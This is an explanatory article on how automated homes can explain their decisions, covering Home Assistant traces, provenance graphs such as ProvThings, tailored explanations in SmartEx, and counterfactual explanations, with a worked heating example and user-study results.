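# Explaining the data, rules and trade-offs behind an automated home's decisions

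## What a household controller decides and what an explanation must cover

In an automated home, software called the controller operates the heating, lights, car charger and other appliances, using measurements and instructions. Sensors measure things such as the temperature of a room, movement in a hallway and the power drawn by a heat pump, an electric machine that moves heat from outdoors into the house. The controller may be a short list of instructions that a resident typed in, or a program that solves an optimisation problem every hour. Home Assistant, a free program for running such a home, has more than 2.28 million active households, 28 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the Open Home Foundation's *Media & press resource*.

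*How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (Ruddick, 2026) dates the first recorded thermostat to the seventeenth century, when Cornelis Drebbel built an egg incubator whose lid opened when heat made alcohol expand. Anyone could work out why the lid was open by looking at it. Controllers now have far more to take into account. Electricity prices can change by the hour, some tariffs penalise high peaks in demand, and a car, a battery and a heat pump may all need power on the same evening.

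Much of a controller's work is sending setpoints, which are target values that a device then maintains by itself. Hoffner and Kaufman (2024) give an example from their own system in *Automation of Smart Homes with Multiple Rule Sources*. A rule requires Joe's room to stay between 21 and 23 °C on summer mornings if he is at home. One layer of software determines that Joe is at home. The next identifies his room and its equipment, and turns the rule into a setpoint of 23 °C for the cooling system. The innermost layer compares the setpoint with the thermometer reading and switches the cooling on or off, without any information about who is at home or why the setpoint is 23 °C. The reason the air conditioner is running is therefore found two layers above it, and the device's own log could show only that the room was warmer than the setpoint.

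### Three kinds of controller

The most common way to program a home is with automation rules, which take the form "when this happens, if these conditions hold, do that". Home Assistant's *Understanding automations* gives the example of a rule that turns on the living-room lights when a resident, Paulus, comes home after sunset. His arrival is the trigger, it being after sunset is the condition, and turning on the lights is the action. Home Assistant's *Automation triggers* explains that a trigger reacts to a change at one moment, not to a lasting state, so if Paulus arrives before sunset, the lights stay off when the sun goes down. Residents may well want an explanation even when, as here, the system does nothing. Rules can also give conflicting orders. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) assign each rule a priority, and when rules conflict, the one with the highest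 priority fires.

Model predictive control starts from a forecast. The controller predicts the next hours, optimises over them, carries out the first step of the best plan and then repeats the whole exercise. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran such a controller for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. Every hour it took in the indoor temperature, the power going to the heat pump and its backup heater, and a forecast of outdoor temperature and sunshine. With a simple model of how fast the house gains and loses heat, it searched for the 24-hour heating plan that made this total as small as possible:

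w_d × (highest power drawn) + sum over the hours of [ w_e × (energy used) + w_c × (degrees away from the target) ]

Each quantity in brackets is an objective that the controller tries to keep low, and each w is a weight that sets how much that objective counts against the others. Here w_d was $0.80 per kilowatt of peak power, w_e was $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, and w_c was the price in dollars of each hour spent one degree off target. The controller sent the thermostat the first planned temperature, rounded to the nearest half degree, and made a new plan an hour later. By six o'clock, a new plan had replaced the one that justified the five o'clock setpoint, and the old plan could be inspected only if somebody had stored it.

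Learned models are the third kind. In reinforcement learning, the method that energy researchers discuss most, the controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and gradually adjusts its strategy to collect more reward. Ruddick observes that these controllers overwhelmingly rely on neural networks, which are hard for anyone to interpret. A controller can combine learning with prediction. Mulayim and colleagues also tested a learned controller in the Indiana house that used the same kind of heat model and the same 24-hour horizon as the predictive controller. But it learned its starting parameters by imitating historical data and revised them every midnight, so identical readings on two evenings could lead to different setpoints.

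The predictive controller saved 18.1 per cent of the heat pump's energy compared with a constant setpoint, and the learned controller saved 20.9 per cent, both adjusted for weather. The uncertainty ranges are wide (roughly 4 to 31 and 3 to 38 per cent), so the estimates do not show which controller saved more. The learned controller kept the house cooler, and the researchers received three reports of discomfort during its month, so a cold resident would have had good reason to ask what it was doing.

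### One question, three kinds of evidence

An explanation of why an automated home did something must cover which data the controller used, which rules applied and how it weighed conflicting objectives. Software that provides such explanations is an explanation layer. *SmartEx* (Sadeghi, Herbold and colleagues, 2024) adds one on top of an existing smart-home system, but a developer can also build one into the controller.

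Some of a controller's data comes straight from sensors, but much of it consists of derived inputs, which are values that software computed or guessed from sensor data, such as "someone is home". *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) gives an example of a wrong guess in an empty apartment. A robot vacuum on its daily run sets off the motion sensor in the entrance hall. One rule turns the movement into a "presence" flag, and another unlocks the front door whenever that flag is set in the daytime. An explanation that read "the door unlocked because someone was home" would report the controller's input correctly but still mislead the owner, because the input was false.

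Catching the error means following the flag back to the sensor. This requires provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and what was done to it on the way. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, describes provenance as a basis for judging the quality, reliability or trustworthiness of data. Sensor values change by the minute, so the system has to save them while it makes the decision, usually in a trace, the stored step-by-step record of one run of the controller. Home Assistant's *Testing automations* describes a trace that covers the trigger, the result of each condition, what each action did, the variables that changed, and the configuration at the time.

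Rules need more than a record of events, partly because the residents did not write all of them. Hoffner and Kaufman list homeowners, local authorities, energy suppliers and system providers among the parties who may want rules in a home. A council may limit noise, for example, and an owner may insist that the house never fall below 5 °C, so that the pipes do not freeze. As Hoffner and Kaufman point out, a controller cannot learn such institutional rules, which come from a body with authority over the home or its supply, by watching the residents, so somebody has to provide them. Such rules are already in use. Under the German rules summarised by the consumer-advice organisation Verbraucherzentrale (2024), a grid operator facing an overload may temporarily "dim" the supply to heat pumps and car chargers, but must always leave 4.2 kW available.

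An explanation of the rules has to identify the text in force that day and who set it. It also has to distinguish a binding rule, which changed the decision, from a rule that applied but ruled out nothing the controller would have chosen. For example, the owner's 5 °C minimum applies all year, but it may never change a setpoint in a house that the residents keep at 20 °C. A list of the rules in force cannot show this difference. To find it, someone has to work out what the controller would have done without the rule, either by rerunning the decision or by reasoning about the result.

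Explaining a trade-off also requires information about the options the controller rejected. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes a mobile robot that must cross a building quickly without hitting obstacles or disturbing people in private areas. Its planner multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results, much as the Indiana controller did. To understand why the robot took a longer route, a person has to know that a shorter one existed, how much collision risk and intrusion it would have involved, and how heavily the planner weighted each. No sensor measured the shorter route because the robot never took it, so the figures for it are predictions, only as accurate as the planner's model.

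Energy has a price but discomfort does not, so Mulayim and colleagues had to construct one. Every twelve hours their predictive controller tried a range of values for w_c, the weight on discomfort, and kept the lowest that held the "predicted percentage of dissatisfied", a standard estimate of how many people would find a room too warm or too cold, under 10 per cent. It then multiplied that value by 1.1 in the daytime and by 0.2 at night, factors that the engineers had tuned by hand. The night factor was low because the occupants had chosen 18 °C for the night and 20 °C for the day, and a heavy penalty for straying from 18 °C would have stopped the house from warming up before morning. A resident awake and cold at three in the morning would learn little from "the controller minimised cost", and more from being told that the controller was counting discomfort at a fifth of the value it had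 just computed. The estimate of dissatisfaction is also doubtful. *Machine Learning for Smart and Energy-Efficient Buildings*, a review by Das, Lin and colleagues (2022), calls it unreliable on the evidence of experiments in real buildings and advises against using it.

When people ask why a home did something, they usually expected something else. A contrastive explanation answers their implied question, "why this rather than that?" Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024), in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, stress that the causes that explain an event against one alternative will not generally explain it against another. For example, "why 20 degrees and not 21?" may be a question about money, and "why 20 and not 19?" a question about comfort. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. Trapp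 and colleagues consider this form especially suited to homes, where residents often want to know what to do differently next time.

Any of these answers can be clear and polite but still wrong. An explanation is faithful if the causes it states are the ones that produced the decision. If an explanation layer generates its explanation afterwards from whatever data are available, that explanation may not be faithful.

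### A worked example

All three questions arise in an invented example. From 17:00 to 20:00, a controller can hold a house at 21, 20 or 19 °C. Electricity costs €0.40 per kilowatt-hour. The residents would like 21 °C, and the controller measures discomfort by squaring the number of degrees below 21 and multiplying by the hours. Squaring gives large shortfalls more weight, so two degrees too cold counts as four times as bad as one, compared with twice as bad under the Indiana formula.

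| Temperature held | Energy over three hours | Cost of energy | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 °C | 6.0 kWh | €2.40 | 0 units |
| 20 °C | 4.5 kWh | €1.80 | 3 units |
| 19 °C | 3.0 kWh | €1.20 | 12 units |

Euros and units of discomfort do not add up until a weight converts one into the other. With a weight in euros per unit, the controller can compute a single total for each row,

total = cost of energy + weight × discomfort,

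and choose the lowest total that the rules allow.

Two institutional rules apply. The grid operator limits the heat pump to 1.6 kW, or 4.8 kWh over the three hours, and the owner forbids any temperature below 16 °C. The power limit is stricter than the 4.2 kW guaranteed in Germany. It is also just below the usual range for a heat pump in a single-family house, which dena (2024), the German energy agency, estimates at about 1.7 to 5.3 kW if the pump delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity. The example uses small figures to keep the arithmetic short.

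The controller sets the house to 20 °C, and a resident asks why.

"To save energy" would be an easy reply, and it might be true. To check it, the resident would need the price and the temperature readings that the controller used, and the forecast behind the three energy figures. The resident would also need to know that two outside parties had rules in force, and whether either rule changed the outcome. Finally, the resident would need the weight, which is not in the table, because its value determines whether the grid operator's limit decided the outcome or was in force without affecting it.

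Researchers and developers have taken five views of what the resident should get. One is that the execution record is itself the explanation, so a home that keeps good traces needs nothing more. Sadeghi and colleagues want explanations tailored to the person asking, because a resident who wrote a rule and a guest who has never heard of it need different information. Hoffner and Kaufman's concern about having many rule-makers leads to a third view, that an explanation must include whose rule applied. Sukkerd and colleagues explain a trade-off through the alternatives that the planner rejected. Ruddick, drawing on the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, would prefer a controller that people can read directly, so that they don't have to trust a separate explanation. The views differ on whether the explanation matches the computation that ran and whether it helps the people in the home. Residents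 can be baffled by a complete trace and satisfied by a false explanation.

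## The view that the execution record is the explanation

Suppose a home's log shows movement in the hallway and someone unlocking the front door at 11:13, then a light coming on at 11:14. Either the movement or the door could have triggered the light, and the log doesn't show which did. Wang, Hassan and colleagues (2018), in *Fear and Logging in the Internet of Things*, use this example to argue that a home should record causes along with events. If the software that switches on the light also stores a link to whatever prompted it, people can look up the cause later instead of guessing.

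The main argument for this view is that the cause of a decision is easiest to record when the controller acts, because the readings, the rule and the result are already in memory. Anyone who infers the cause from logs afterwards has to choose among several explanations that fit. An installer can also check the record against the devices without relying on anyone's summary. People can later use the record to answer questions that nobody had in mind when the software made it. A resident can use a trace to find out why Tuesday evening was cold, and a month later the installer may see in the same trace that a sensor was already failing. On this view, a friendlier explanation can only select from the record, because anything it added would be something that did not happen.

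### What a Home Assistant trace contains

Home Assistant makes such a record every time an automation runs. Its July release notes, *2026.7* (Frenck, 2026), give the example of a rule that turns on the heating when the bedroom drops below 18 °C. Suppose the owner adds the condition that someone must be home, and one night the bedroom cools from 18.1 to 17.9 °C.

The trace of that run shows the rule's steps in order, starting with the trigger and the data that set it off, then the condition, then the action. Selecting a step also shows the activity it caused. Because the trace stores the rule's configuration, it still contains the 18 even if someone changes the rule to 16 the next morning. It does not record who set the rule or with what authority.

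Runs that end without taking any action also leave traces. If Paulus, from the earlier example, comes home before sunset, the trace of his arrival ends with "Stopped because a condition failed". Sunset leaves no trace because it is not one of the rule's triggers. Some triggers also produce traces marked "Did not trigger" when they detect a relevant change but do not start the automation.

A trace can show that an action ran even though the device did nothing. Home Assistant's *Troubleshooting automations* describes two such cases. If a rule is set to turn on the lights in an area that has none, the software skips the action without reporting an error. If a lamp is offline, the software usually skips it and puts a warning in a separate log.

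By default, Home Assistant keeps the last five traces of each automation. Owners can raise the number, but only by editing the automation as text. A run that stops at its first condition still counts toward the five. If an automation adjusts the heating every hour, the trace from 3 a.m. is gone by 8 a.m., quite possibly before the resident who was cold has asked about it.

Traces survive an ordinary restart because the software saves them when it shuts down and reloads them when it starts. A power cut erases everything recorded since the last restart. In the forum thread *Automation issue since HA 2026.1.0*, a user who had set the limit to 50 found only four traces after an update, and someone replied that updates always wipe them. The current documentation contradicts that reply, but an owner who needs an archive should probably download the traces.

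Testing a rule by hand produces a different kind of trace. The "Run actions" command skips the trigger and the automation's conditions, although conditions inside the list of actions still apply. A successful test does not show that the rule would have run on its own. For a fuller test, owners can enter a false sensor state, such as a temperature, that sets off the real trigger. The whole rule then runs, real devices respond, and the trace records the false temperature.

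### Complaints about traces, and what changed

The September 2024 forum thread *Why are automation traces so hard to read?* opens with an example in which the details of one step gave a time, the result "true", and two matching states, "off" and "off", but didn't name the device they belonged to. Some users defended the tool in their replies. One called it invaluable with practice, and another suggested first studying the trace of a working automation. The original poster still held that a function people have to be taught is not finished. *HA Automation*, a page on the website libe.net, makes the same complaint about unnamed conditions, and its author submitted a code change to the project to add the missing details.

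Users on the Home Assistant forum were still asking in June 2025 and April 2026 why traces could not be easier to understand, or easier to use when an automation runs very often. A few threads cannot show how common the problem is, since people who give up on traces may never post. The documentation does now list a tab with the selected step's configuration, where a user can look up which device the condition tested.

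Most of the changes in 2026 made the right trace easier to find. In July, Home Assistant rebuilt Activity, its log of everything that happens in the home, as a timeline that marks whether a person, an automation or an outside service caused a change. But Frenck (2026) concedes in *2026.9* that finding out why something changed still meant guessing which automation was responsible, opening its trace and working backward. A recent redesign had also removed the sentence identifying where an entry came from. Since September, selecting an entry opens the whole chain, from whatever started it, through any automations or scripts, to the change.

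Automations can also call scripts, which are saved lists of actions, and each script run has its own trace. Until November, a user had to find the right trace by comparing timestamps. According to Releasebot's *Home Assistant Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the project's announcements, the calling step now links to the run it started. The same update added a searchable list of every action, with its targets, cause and associated data. In December, AI assistants gained tools for understanding traces, so a resident may be able to get an answer from a trace without opening it.

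### Following values as well as events

The chain in Activity connects one event to the next. A full provenance record also traces values through the calculations that produced them. PROV, the W3C's data model for provenance, has three building blocks. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process that uses or produces data, and an agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for them.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the model with a kitchen light. A motion sensor (an agent) runs its sensing process (an activity), which generates a "motion detected" event (an entity). A home app's process uses that event and prompts the light's "on" command. PROV gives these links standard names, such as "used", "was generated by" or "was derived from". The links between data and processes point backward in time and never form a loop, so anyone who follows them from the light will reach its causes.

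Their system, ProvThings, built graphs of this kind for Samsung's SmartThings, a platform that ran small home apps on Samsung's servers. It used instrumentation, which means adding lines to a program so that it reports what it is doing. Recording every instruction would have produced too much to read, so the tool started from the commands that matter, such as unlocking a door. It worked out which parts of the program and which data could affect those commands, and added recording lines only there. An average app of 280 lines needed 24 extra lines, compared with 108 for recording everything, plus a shared library of about 200 lines. A separate server then merged the reports from all apps and devices into one graph.

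Recording slowed the home down slightly. Across 236 apps in a simulator, it increased the time from an event to the resulting action by 20.6 per cent, or about 75 milliseconds. The 5 per cent figure in the paper's summary comes from tests of only two apps, with a real siren and real text messages. A busy day of 500 events took about 260 kilobytes of storage. At that rate a year would take less than 100 megabytes, so disk space is a poor reason for keeping only five traces.

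Using the execution record as the explanation raises a privacy problem, because a Home Assistant trace can contain passwords, the names of people in the home and the location of someone's phone. Wang and colleagues recommend letting residents choose how much detail the system records, how long it keeps the data and who may see them.

An invented burglary illustrates what ProvThings could trace. Alice comes home to find her front door open and her belongings gone. A month earlier, an app meant to lock the door when everyone leaves had secretly fetched the word "unlock" from an attacker's website and stored it. On the day of the theft, a presence sensor reported that Alice was out, and a second app set the home to "Away". That change started a timer in the malicious app, which then carried out the stored command. An investigator can follow the graph backward from the lock through both apps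 to the website, or forward from the attack to find that the app also sent a text message and requested its next instruction from the website. A set of five recent traces might well have lost the fetch from a month earlier.

Ordinary mistakes leave the same kind of record. A SmartThings customer wanted a switch to turn itself off after two minutes, but it stayed on. According to the researchers, a support worker could follow the graph from the switch to a timer set to 2000. The customer had assumed the timer counted milliseconds, but it counted seconds, so the switch would have stayed on for over half an hour.

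To test whether the graphs were complete, Wang and colleagues wrote apps for 26 known kinds of attack. Two of the researchers worked out by hand what each graph should contain, and ProvThings recovered every element in all 26. This is good evidence that the method works inside programs it has instrumented. However, the researchers chose and wrote the attacks themselves, and ran them all on a platform they assumed was trustworthy.

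The people who built the execution record did not test it with residents. They expected the full graph to confuse ordinary consumers and thought most households would need something more, so they designed WhyThis, a simpler app that shows a shortened graph with a paragraph of text.

### The inputs in the worked example

In the worked example, a controller held a house at 20 °C from 17:00 to 20:00. The table gives an invented record of four inputs to that decision. It adds the assumption that the controller counts discomfort only if its "someone is home" input is "yes".

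| Input | Value | Time | Origin | Processing | If missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room temperature | 19.4 °C | Measured at 16:58 | Battery-powered sensor in the living room | Average of the last three readings | Keep the last value for 30 minutes, then use the hallway sensor |
| Someone is home | Yes | Computed at 16:59 | Hallway motion sensor (last movement 16:41) and two phones (both away) | "Yes" if there was movement in the last 30 minutes or a phone is at home | Assume "yes" |
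| Electricity price | €0.40 per kWh | Downloaded at 13:10 | Supplier's price feed | Market price plus taxes and fees | Use yesterday's price for the same hours |
| Power limit | 1.6 kW until 20:00 | Received at 16:45 | Grid operator's signal | Converted to 4.8 kWh over three hours | Keep the last signal until it expires |

In PROV, "someone is home" is an entity derived from three others (the movement and the two phone locations). The test in the fifth column is the activity that generated it.

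If a resident asks which data the controller used, the answer could be "someone was home". The record supports the more cautious answer that the hallway sensor detected movement at 16:41, both phones were away, and the software treats recent movement as presence. If the movement came from a robot vacuum, as in the apartment that Marghalani and colleagues describe, the house was empty. With a correct input, the controller would have given discomfort no weight and chosen 19 °C, at a cost of €1.20 instead of €1.80.

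The price of €0.40 could be today's, or yesterday's if the feed had failed, and a log that stores only values would not show which. If today's real price was €0.10, holding the house at 21 °C instead of 20 °C would have cost 15 cents more, not 60, so an explanation based on the old price would exaggerate the saving from the lower temperature. The record also has to identify the kind of price, because a source can provide more than one. Home Assistant's connection to the energy service EnergyZero, for example, now provides both the market price and an all-in price, according to Releasebot.

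Suppose the link to the grid operator failed at 16:50 and the operator lifted the limit at 16:55. The controller would still apply the 1.6 kW limit, but "the grid operator is limiting the heat pump" would no longer be true. The accurate answer is that a limit arrived at 16:45 and the controller has received no signal since 16:50. The system can give that answer only if the record includes the age of the signal and the state of the connection.

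The age of a room reading matters for the same reason. If the sensor's battery dies at two in the afternoon and the software keeps using the last reading of 19.4 °C, the controller will plan the evening around that temperature even though the room may have cooled by several degrees, and its energy figures will be too low. According to Releasebot, some battery-powered Shelly devices gained a "last seen" value in November, which makes it easier to spot a sensor that has stopped reporting.

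Missing values can also be mistaken for real readings. In Home Assistant, a condition such as "the bedroom is below 18 °C" fails both when the bedroom is warm and when the sensor is unavailable. The resident gets no heating either way, and only the recorded sensor state shows why. After a restart, the software counts each state's duration from the time of the restart, so a hallway that has been quiet for three hours can fail a test for 30 minutes of quiet.

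The triggers that became standard in July handle unknown and unavailable states automatically. Frenck presents this as a relief for people who write rules, and it probably is. But the owner can no longer read the fallback in the rule itself, so a trace has to record which fallback the trigger applied.

Derived inputs can be wrong even when every sensor works. Home Assistant's connection to Opower, a service that supplies meter data, used to calculate a home's electricity purchases from its net use. This understated purchases in homes with solar panels, and on a sunny day it could show none at all. Since October it has used the meter's own import and export readings. Provenance would have shown that the old figure was calculated, though it would not have corrected it.

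Owners can also change the evidence after a decision. A feature added in November lets them repair a sensor's graph by deleting a faulty stretch from its long-term statistics. If a reading in that stretch had switched off the heating, the statistics would no longer contain the cause. A trace therefore needs its own copy of each value, since a link to the sensor's history may later point to deleted data.

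### Where the record stops

Many devices contain software that the home's controller cannot inspect. When someone presses a button on such a device, or a schedule stored inside it takes effect, Home Assistant may show only "No cause was recorded for this activity". Manufacturers can make their devices report more. In November, some Shelly devices began to report the source of their last command, and Mitsubishi heat pumps connected through the company's online service began to report which of their protective functions were active. A record can then show that frost protection was on, but not the calculation that turned it on.

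Some devices send no information back. Home Assistant can control some air conditioners by infrared, like a remote control, but without a receiver it cannot confirm that the signal arrived. The record then contains the command and an assumed state. If someone standing in front of the transmitter blocks the signal, the record will show the air conditioner as cooling while the room gets warmer.

Online services raise a similar problem. The home can store a price forecast or a car maker's charging plan, along with its sender and arrival time, but the reasons behind it remain on the company's servers. ProvThings avoided part of this problem by assuming that Samsung's servers and the devices had not been compromised. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a compromised device could send false messages and so produce a false graph.

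Even a complete record of what the controller did can include too much. A program may read the humidity every minute and never use it, and a list of everything it read would make humidity look like a reason. ProvThings reduces this problem by leaving out data that cannot reach an important command, but it cannot remove data that reached the command and made no difference. For example, an optimising controller includes the electricity price in every total, so the price counts as "used" in every decision, even when it made no difference.

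In the worked example, the trace correctly shows that the controller used an electricity price of €0.40. However, the controller would also have chosen 20 °C at €0.20, because cheaper electricity makes 19 °C less attractive and 21 °C would still have exceeded the grid operator's limit. Finding out whether the price mattered requires a second calculation with a different price. A trace that records every input provides the starting figures for that calculation.

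## The view that explanations should be built for the person who asks

Supporters of tailored explanations accept that a home should keep good records, but they do not regard a record as an explanation. When a resident asks why the bedroom is cold, a full record includes much that the resident did not ask about. Trapp (2024), in *Generation of Counterfactual Explanations in Smart Environments*, cites research showing that people usually consider only one or two causes when they explain an event, and prefer to leave out the rest. Sadeghi and colleagues add that people ask for different reasons, such as to learn how the system works or to find out whom to blame, and a causal chain written for an engineer may not help with either.

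One objection is that somebody has to decide what to leave out. A resident who receives one sentence cannot see what the software omitted, so these designs depend on how well the software selects facts as well as on the facts it starts with.

### How SmartEx chooses an answer

SmartEx runs alongside Home Assistant and reads Home Assistant's rules, device states and log. Its main example is a television in an office kitchen. Bob has written a rule that mutes the television if it is playing during a meeting in a nearby room. Alice, a colleague, puts on music at lunch and the television goes silent. She unmutes it, and it mutes again. Bob sees her struggling but does not think of his rule, because he is unaware of the meeting. On another day the same thing happens to Dana, a visitor waiting alone in the kitchen who has not touched anything.

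SmartEx first looks for the rule that muted the television. It collects every rule that includes that action, then works backward through the last few minutes of the log. It keeps the rule whose other actions all happened at the same moment as the muting and whose conditions were true beforehand. If no rule fits, perhaps because someone used the remote control, the search returns nothing. Sadeghi and colleagues assume that a home has no duplicate or conflicting rules, so only one can fit, but this may not be true of real homes. Home Assistant's own trace would identify the rule without a search, provided the software had not yet deleted the trace.

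The answer can take one of four forms, which the researchers call views:

- The full view gives the rule, its author and the events that set it off.
- The fact view gives only the events.
- The rule view gives only the rule.
- The simplified view states that a rule caused the event and who wrote it, but not what the rule is.

SmartEx chooses a view by checking, in a fixed order, what the person is doing (working, in a meeting or on a break), how often the same event has puzzled them in the past three months, their technical skill, and their role (owner, co-worker or guest). At each step it removes the views that do not suit the person. For example, someone on a break may be shown any of the four views, but if they are asking for the second time, SmartEx removes the full view as too detailed and the simplified view as too abstract. After the last check, it shows the most detailed view that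 remains.

In the demonstration, all three people were on a break, technically skilled and asking for the first time, so only their roles differed. Bob, as the owner, learned that there was a meeting in room 1 and that the television was playing. Alice received the same facts plus the text of the rule and Bob's name. Dana learned only that Bob had set up a rule and that it had just fired.

The answer Bob gets shows a weakness in using someone's role to represent what they know. The fact view suits a person who remembers the rule, but in the story Bob has not realised that his rule is involved, and the answer doesn't mention it. He could probably work it out from the mention of the meeting, but a resident who wrote forty rules two years ago might not be able to.

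The order of the checks creates another problem. SmartEx skips any check that would remove every remaining view, and it checks role last. Suppose Dana returns and asks about the television again. Her second request removes the simplified view, the one meant for guests. The published procedure would then apparently skip the role check and show her the fact view, including the meeting that Bob did not want visitors to hear about. Checking role first would prevent this.

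Choosing a view also requires more data about people. SmartEx stores names, roles and past explanations, but relies on other services to detect whether someone is in a meeting. Meeting status is a derived input, like the "someone is home" flag, and can be wrong in the same ways.

A poor selection matters less when people can ask follow-up questions. *V-SHiNE* (Sadeghi, Scholz and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated home that runs in a web browser and can give explanations automatically, on request or in a chat. In its example, a resident cannot turn off a heater and learns that the room is below 15 °C. The resident asks a further question and learns the underlying cause: a window is open and it is cold outside. The group has used the simulator to compare tailored and fixed explanations with 159 participants, but leaves the results to a separate paper.

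SmartEx works only for rule-based controllers, although its designers allowed for other kinds to be added. In the worked example, its search would find nothing because no rule set the house to 20 °C.

### Guessing what the person expected

A contrastive explanation has to address what the person expected. Herbold and colleagues extended SmartEx to infer this. If an error occurred, the extension treats the result of the last rule that fired before the error as the expected one. Otherwise it scores the rules that could have produced a different result, on the assumption that people expect rules they wrote, rules that fire often and rules that the system has already explained to them. If some other rule fired, it also looks for rules with similar conditions, since the person may have thought that one of those applied.

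The similarity score is the number of conditions that two rules share, divided by the number of distinct conditions across the two rules. For example, one rule turns on a fan if the room is above 25 °C and someone is in it. Another turns on the air conditioning if the room is above 25 °C, someone is in it and it is summer. They share two of the three distinct conditions, so their similarity is 2/3.

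To combine the scores, the extension uses a standard ranking method called TOPSIS. It rescales each criterion, then constructs an imaginary best rule with the highest value on every criterion and an imaginary worst rule with the lowest. Each real rule receives

score = distance from worst ÷ (distance from worst + distance from best),

which is 1 for a rule that matches the best on everything and 0 for one that matches the worst.

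In the researchers' test, an office has a status light beside the meeting-room door. Alice leaves a meeting, sees most of the group in the hallway and wonders why the light is still orange. A few people are still inside.

| Rule Alice may have expected | Similarity | Alice wrote it | Times fired | Times explained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green when the room is empty | 0.333 | Yes | 65 | 3 | 0.830 |
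| All lights off in the evening | 0 | Yes | 90 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Blue if rain is expected at lunch | 0 | No | 4 | 4 | 0.356 |

The extension correctly guesses green. Its explanation for Alice is that the light is orange instead of green because the software detected people in the room, and it also includes the state of the door sensor. Herbold and colleagues invented the counts in the "fired" and "explained" columns and gave all four criteria equal weight. The test therefore shows how the calculation works, but not how often the guess would be right in a real home.

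The extension can correctly guess what a user expected and still give an unhelpful answer. Bob wrote the rain rule to remind colleagues to take an umbrella. It is raining at lunchtime, so he expects the light to be blue, and the extension guesses this. It words the comparison to match, but gives him the same reason it gives Alice, because its template always inserts the conditions of the rule that fired. That reason is enough for Alice, since an empty room would have turned the light green. But if rain was in the forecast, Bob's condition was also true, and he needs to know why the meeting rule took precedence over his.

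In another test, Alice arrives in the morning to find the light off because the door is not fully shut. The explanation she gets is that there was movement in the room *or* the door sensor was not closed. The software had both readings and could have shown which applied.

A wrong guess does less harm because the sentence includes the outcome the software assumed, so the person can see that it answered a different question. The extension cannot yet handle deleted rules. If a housemate deleted the rule for a light last week, a resident waiting for that light to come on will get an answer about something else.

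### What would have changed the outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued in 2017 that counterfactual explanations can be useful without anyone looking inside the system that made the decision. They wrote about automated decisions under the European Union's data protection law. In Trapp's summary, they want an explanation to help people understand a decision, give them a basis for reversing a wrong one, and tell them what would have to change for a better result. Their counterfactuals have a fixed form: the system returned one result because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned another if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same.

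Finding such a statement only requires running the system again with different inputs. In the worked example, the house would have been at 19 °C if the controller had thought nobody was home. A resident who wants a smaller bill can use that without seeing the formula or the weight on discomfort. One criticism is that the resident learns one way to get a different result but not whether the formula was reasonable.

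Trapp and colleagues adapted the idea to rule-based homes. Their software reads every rule but keeps the details out of the answer. It takes the expected outcome from Herbold and colleagues' extension and sorts the relevant rules into two groups. "Disturbing" rules have true conditions and conflict with the outcome the person wanted. They include rules that a higher-priority rule is currently overriding, because those would take effect if the higher-priority rule stopped. "Appropriate" rules could produce the wanted outcome, whether or not their conditions are true.

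The software then works out what would have had to be different. It can make an appropriate rule fire, which requires all of that rule's conditions to be true and a priority high enough to override the disturbing rules. It can also switch off a disturbing rule by making one of its conditions false. Many cases need both. Either a person or another rule might change a condition, so the software repeats the search for those other rules. If some rule would immediately restore the old condition, the software has to switch off that rule too. It discards any way of firing a rule that takes more than three changes.

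A filter then removes advice that people cannot follow. A person can turn down a heater directly, but can make some other changes only by triggering a rule. In Trapp's example, staff cannot open a laboratory door themselves, but a rule opens it when the manager is on the same floor, so they could ask the manager to come up. The software keeps impossible changes, such as a change in the weather or the time, only when it finds nothing that the person can do.

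Four scores are used to rank the remaining options. Sparsity is the number of changes, and fewer is better. Temporality is the time since the proposed state last occurred, and it is used because people more readily imagine undoing something recent. Proximity counts how many other things in the home would change as a result, including through other rules. Abnormality measures how unusual a state is, so that the answer tends to undo unusual events and propose normal ones. TOPSIS combines the scores, and a template turns the top-ranked option into a sentence such as "The TV would be on if it was not after 11 pm."

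Trapp and colleagues illustrate the method with Alice, who wants a dark living room and finds the lamp on. Four rules affect it.

| Rule | Condition | Lamp | Priority number | True now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR-1 | It is after 5 p.m. | On | 4 | Yes |
| DR-2 | The sun has set | On | 2 | Yes |
| AR-1 | The weather is sunny | Off | 1 | No |
| AR-2 | The room is empty | Off | 3 | No |

Their answer, that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty, is false under these rules. If 4 is the highest priority, DR-1 overrides every other rule and the lamp stays on in an empty room. If 1 is the highest, as the researchers' working implies, AR-2 overrides DR-1, but DR-2 overrides AR-2 and the lamp still stays on. An empty room would be enough to keep the lamp off only if the sun had not set. The published answer seems to include the condition a person can control, the empty room, and leave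 out the sunset.

The answer would be correct if AR-1 and AR-2 swapped numbers and 1 were the highest priority, so this is more likely a mistake in the example than a fault in the software. The software could catch such errors by applying its proposed change and rerunning the rules before it answers. Even a corrected answer would be of little use to Alice, who wants to be in the dark room herself.

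### What 17 people preferred

Trapp and colleagues compared their counterfactual answers with SmartEx's ordinary causal ones. They recruited 17 people through personal contacts and interviewed each for about 15 minutes, showing them six puzzling scenes on slides with pictures and sounds. The first four scenes took place in an office and the last two in a shared flat. After each scene, participants ranked a causal answer, a counterfactual answer and no explanation. The researchers supplied the expected outcome, so the study did not test whether software can infer it.

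| Scene | Causal answer | Counterfactual answer | Most first places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music starts as the participant enters a room | No meeting is on and the room is not empty | It would be off during a meeting | Causal |
| The meeting room is locked | It is before 8:30 | It would be open if it was not before 8:30 | Causal |
| The lights return to 70% | Only one person is in the room | They would be at 100% with a device connected to the projector | Counterfactual |
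| The music does not start | No rule ran | It would play if there was no meeting | Counterfactual |
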